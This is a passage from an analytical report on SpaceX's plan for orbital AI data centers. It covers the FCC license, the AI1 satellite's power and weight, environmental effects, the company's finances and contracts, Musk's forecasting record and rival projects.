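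The number of satellites would be the bigger problem. If SpaceX put 833,000 of them in a dawn-dusk orbit 500 kilometers up, about 100,000 would be above the horizon for an observer beneath the orbit at sunset. Most would be too low and faint to see with the naked eye, but they would be visible through a telescope until about 90 minutes after sunset and again from 90 minutes before sunrise. Van Berkel adds that each satellite's waste heat would be a major nuisance for infrared astronomy, and that a European radio telescope has already picked up radio noise leaking from Starlink satellites.

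Ten thousand launches would emit about 30 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less than 0.1% of the world's fossil fuel emissions. Rockets also release soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere, where both last longer and can do more harm than at ground level.

The satellites themselves may pollute more when they burn up at the end of their lives, because their aluminum turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration of 10,000 tons of satellites re-entering each year. The particles gathered at altitudes of 10 to 30 kilometers, mostly outside the tropics. They changed temperatures higher up by as much as 1.5°C and made the springtime ozone hole less severe. But aluminum oxide can also help chlorine destroy ozone, so the overall effect is uncertain.

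Launching 1 GW a year, Musk's target for the end of 2027, would eventually bring down the same 10,000 tons annually. Launching 100 GW a year would bring down a hundred times as much, far more than that simulation covered.

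## What have SpaceX and its rivals done since the interview?

Since the interview, SpaceX has gained a license, a satellite design, a chip supplier and a lot of money from new shareholders, but it has not yet launched a computing satellite. All the AI computing it added in 2026 is on the ground, and it plans to add several times as much on the ground by the end of 2027.

### Permission for a million satellites

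In January SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. It asked the agency to skip the usual round in which rivals can file competing applications, arguing that the benefits of a quick license were "foreseeable rather than speculative". According to a February FCC notice, the satellites would send data mainly by laser, to each other and through Starlink. SpaceX also asked to use some radio frequencies, on the condition that it doesn't interfere with other users and gets no protection from their interference.

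The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the satellites by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the approval has conditions and that the FCC deferred its decision on part of the application.

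A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would provide 120 GW of computing. The FCC's deadlines would let SpaceX spread the launches over 14 years, an average of less than 9 GW a year, compared with Musk's goal of 100 GW a year. SpaceX could launch faster than the deadlines require, but they aren't evidence that the FCC expects it to meet Musk's schedule.

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up. SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 kilometers, so the deferred part of its request may include the higher orbits, which get the most sunlight but are also the worst for debris. Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, satellites at the approved altitudes will spend 13 to 23 minutes of each orbit in shadow at the worst time of year.

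### 120 or 150 kilowatts?

Musk presented the AI1 satellite on 8 June. Some reports give its power as 150 kilowatts and others as 120. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) quotes Musk as saying "150kW peak, 120kW sustained". Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, said xAI's experience on the ground showed that a satellite with a 150-kilowatt peak could support an average of 120 kilowatts of computing. The lower figure is better for calculating a constellation's total computing capacity.

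SpaceX has published enough other details to check the design roughly. It expects 250 watts from each square meter of solar panel and plans a 110-square-meter radiator that sheds about 1,400 watts per square meter from its two faces combined. It also expects about 70 kilowatts per ton, though it's unclear whether that is peak or average power.

| | At 150 kW (peak) | At 120 kW (sustained) |
|---|---|---|
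| Solar panels needed | 600 square meters | 480 square meters |
| Radiator temperature needed | 67°C | 48°C |
| Satellite weight, if 70 kW per ton refers to this figure | 2.1 tons | 1.7 tons |

The temperatures are calculated from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, assuming a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 that absorbs no heat. A real radiator would absorb some, so it would be somewhat hotter. Gaalema and colleagues put the limit for coolant at about 60°C. By that limit, AI1 looks able to run at 120 kilowatts all day, but probably not at 150 kilowatts for long. The panels would be larger than the 350 square meters that more efficient cells would need, which suggests that SpaceX plans to use cheap cells.

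The weight matters more for the forecast. At 70 kilowatts per ton, AI1 falls 30% short of the 100 Musk assumed. Launching 100 GW of AI1 satellites a year would mean lifting 1.4 million tons on about 14,300 flights, instead of 10,000. Still, 70 kilowatts per ton would be more than twice Turyshev's best estimate for a conventional design. Musk called AI1 "a draft version of Version One", and satellites usually get heavier between the draft design and launch.

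### Chips, a factory and a launch date

SpaceX had named the constellation Starmind by 25 June, when Wall (2026) reported the name in *Another 'Star' is born*. On 4 August, SpaceX announced that it was partnering with Nvidia to develop AI1's computing hardware, according to the broker XTB. Hively (2026) covered the choice of chips later that month in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*.

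Using Nvidia's chips makes sense for the first satellites because SpaceX has no date for its own. Tesla joined the TeraFab chip project in March and Intel in April. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June version of its prospectus, states that the partners had not yet settled any timelines or spending. Until it has its own chips, SpaceX will have to compete with other AI companies for Nvidia's.

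SpaceX plans to build the satellites at Gigasat, a new factory in Bastrop, Texas. The site covers more than 1,000 acres, and SpaceX wants it to produce satellites and solar cells by the end of 2027.

The planned date of the first launch moved earlier over the summer. On 1 June SpaceX expected to begin deploying computing satellites "as early as 2028". On 10 June Tech Times reported plans for two prototypes in early 2027, and by August Musk was aiming for the fourth quarter of 2027. These dates may be compatible if the earliest refers only to prototypes. They are harder to reconcile with Musk's hope of launching at a rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027, when the factory is supposed to be only starting up.

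### What SpaceX told investors

The prospectus supports much of what Musk said in February and repeats the goal of launching 100 GW, or about a million tons, a year. That is about 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons that SpaceX's Falcon rockets had ever carried to orbit. The company's list of achievements includes completed ones, such as the first landing of an orbital rocket booster, but also the claim that it is "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale."

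SpaceX was more careful than Musk about cost. It wrote that data centers in orbit "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", but gave no date in that passage. In an earlier draft, quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), it warned that the orbital projects rely on "unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability". The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasts this with Musk's remark at Davos that putting AI in space was a "no-brainer".

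The warning is weak evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and a long list of them protects the company if shareholders later sue, so SpaceX would probably have included something similar even if its engineers were sure of success. The missing date is slightly better evidence, because a company can get into trouble for promises it has no good basis for, and SpaceX wrote "eventually" where its chief executive had said 36 months. SpaceX also told a regulator that the benefits weren't speculative and, three months later, told investors that the technology was unproven.

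SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that the first satellites were still planned for 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). He also gave a target of 5 to 10 GW of data center capacity on the ground by 2027, with further growth in 2028 as the orbital plans develop.

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on 20 October. Revenue rose 161% to $14.6 billion, and the AI division brought in $7.56 billion of that, more than Starlink did (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). None of the computing revenue came from orbit.

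### Growth on the ground

SpaceX had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. To reach 5 GW by the end of 2027, it would have to add 3.6 GW in a year and a half, equivalent to 30,000 AI1 satellites. Reaching 10 GW would take another 5 GW.

SpaceX may find it harder to raise the money than to get the power. At Epoch AI's prices of about $44,000 per kilowatt for chips and buildings, the extra 3.6 GW would cost $158 billion and 8.6 GW would cost $378 billion. SpaceX's capital spending on rockets, Starlink and AI totaled $19.6 billion in the third quarter, a rate that would come to $118 billion over six quarters. SpaceX would therefore have to spend faster than it does now to reach even the lower target, unless it leases some of the capacity.

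Other AI companies are helping to pay for this. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a prospectus passage quoted in cachecow's *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion thread. Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month. In the second quarter, when the Anthropic contract was just starting, SpaceX earned $1.6 billion from such deals.

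SpaceX's third-quarter figure for its AI division also includes Grok, the social network X and the newly acquired coding tool Cursor, so it overstates the income from renting out computers. Anthropic's contract at full price is worth $3.75 billion a quarter. The division earned $818 million in the first quarter, before any of these contracts began. If its older businesses didn't shrink, outside computing customers paid between $3.75 billion and $6.7 billion in the third quarter.

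The later years of that income look less certain. Anthropic's payments would total about $45 billion by May 2029, but SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX counts only sales that customers can't cancel.

### Is SpaceX betting against its own forecast?

Building on the ground is consistent with the forecast, because Musk expects orbit to be the better place for AI only once launch is cheap, which it isn't yet. At an event for the TeraFab in March, he said AI in space would make sense "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number". The prospectus also describes SpaceX building computing capacity on Earth first and extending it to space later.

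Someone certain that orbit will be cheaper by 2029 could still reasonably build a data center on Earth in 2027. Once the building is paid for, the owner will keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Cheap computing from orbit could push rents down before the owner recovers the investment, so the owner would want customers to sign long contracts.

The expansion fits less well with Musk's remark that "you can't scale very much on Earth". SpaceX hopes to reach ten gigawatts within two years of the interview, a third of what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. If it succeeds, other companies with enough money can probably do something similar, and the shortage that is supposed to drive customers into orbit will be milder.

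Anthropic's contract may provide a useful test of Musk's forecast. It ends three months after the last date in the forecast, and Anthropic will then need to renew it or find computing elsewhere. If orbit is the cheapest place for AI by then, SpaceX should be able to charge Anthropic less for capacity on satellites than for the same capacity in Memphis, without losing money on the satellites.

### What Musk stood to gain

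Musk made the forecast four months before SpaceX sold shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the company planned to sell 555,555,555 shares at about $135 each, raising $75 billion in the largest stock offering on record. SpaceX was aiming for a total value of $1.75 trillion, or 94 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* argues that only a company about to change history could justify such a price. It would have been hard to persuade investors to pay that much for rockets and internet service alone, and orbital computing gave them a much bigger market to imagine.

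The timing also gave Musk a reason to prefer an early date. The unexplained jump in his forecast between November and January came around the time SpaceX filed its application and bought xAI. The jump may have been salesmanship, or SpaceX may have decided in those weeks to put serious money into the project, which would be a fair reason to expect it sooner.

Musk can't sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027, which weakens the idea that he wanted a quick profit. But a high share price in June let SpaceX raise more money while giving up less of the company, which benefited him immediately. The earliest date in his forecast is August 2028, after the restriction on his shares ends.

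All of this is a reason to give little weight to Musk's confidence, since he would have had cause to sound sure whether or not he was. It doesn't show that the forecast is false, because the price of a launch and the lifespan of a chip don't depend on who benefits from them. The same caution applies to critics such as Sam Altman, who has dismissed the idea that Starmind could provide much capacity, because OpenAI, which he heads, is committed to enormous data centers on the ground.

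### Musk's record with dates

Musk's earlier forecasts tell us more than his motives do. The examples below all had a clear deadline.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018, about five years late |
| Tesla builds 500,000 cars a year | 2014 | 2020 | Met, with about 510,000 |
| The same target, two years sooner | 2016 | 2018 | Missed, with about 255,000 |
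| A 100 MW battery in South Australia | 2017 | 100 days after the contract took effect | Met, in about two months |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in June 2025 |
| Starship reaches orbit | 28 September 2019 | Within six months | 28 September 2026, exactly seven years later |
| Starship delivers its first payload to orbit | June 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Met in September |

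This is a selection, and people remember Musk's spectacular misses better than the targets he hit, but there seems to be a pattern. He did well when the technology already existed and his company mainly had to build or install it, but was years late when a rocket or a piece of software still had to work for the first time. Orbital computing belongs mostly in the second group, because SpaceX knows how to mass-produce satellites but doesn't yet know how to reuse a Starship or keep thousands of AI chips running in orbit.

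Musk set a year for Tesla to reach 500,000 cars, then moved the target up. Tesla missed the new date badly but reached 500,000 in the year he originally named. He has similarly moved up his date for orbital computing, and even his original range, late 2029 to late 2030, is earlier than nearly all the independent estimates.

Starship met a deadline when it carried its first satellites in September, but it carried only 26, while the prospectus had described a rocket able to carry up to 60. Musk said at Davos that he hoped Starship would become fully reusable in 2026, but that looks unlikely, since SpaceX has caught one ship and not flown it again. He has also forecast that SpaceX will have $1 trillion in revenue by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. At the company's third-quarter pace, revenue is about $58 billion a year, so it would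 have to grow 17-fold.

### What rivals are planning

Several other groups want to put computing in orbit, and most are working to later dates or on a smaller scale.

| Who | In orbit so far | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A prototype with four AI chips, since October 2026 | Two prototypes by early 2027 |
| Blue Origin | No computing satellites | Up to 51,600 satellites |
| Starcloud | One satellite with an Nvidia H100, since November 2025 | Up to 88,000 satellites |
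| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 12 small computing satellites, launched in May 2025 | 2,800 satellites |
| A group backed by the city of Beijing | Still at the test stage | More than 1 GW, in stages up to 2035 |
| China's main state space company, CASC | Still planning | A gigawatt-scale system within about five years of January 2026 |

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for Project Sunrise. The project's 51,600 satellites would provide about 6 GW at AI1's average power. In October 2025 Bezos predicted that data centers in space would cost less than those on the ground within "the next couple of decades". He has much the same commercial interest as Musk, since Blue Origin also sells launches and wants to operate satellites, but his timeline is much longer than Musk's three years.

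Google and Starcloud have used SpaceX rockets so far. If Starship makes launches cheap, SpaceX will decide how much of the saving to pass on to its competitors. That gives Blue Origin and the Chinese groups a reason to develop their own large reusable rockets, whatever they think of Musk's timetable.

The Chinese projects are harder to explain by a shortage of electricity, because China is adding power faster than any other country. The 12 satellites from ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab process data in orbit so that satellites don't have to send all of it to the ground. Processing data this way is a much smaller market than chatbots, but it doesn't depend on a power crisis on Earth or launches at $100 per kilogram.
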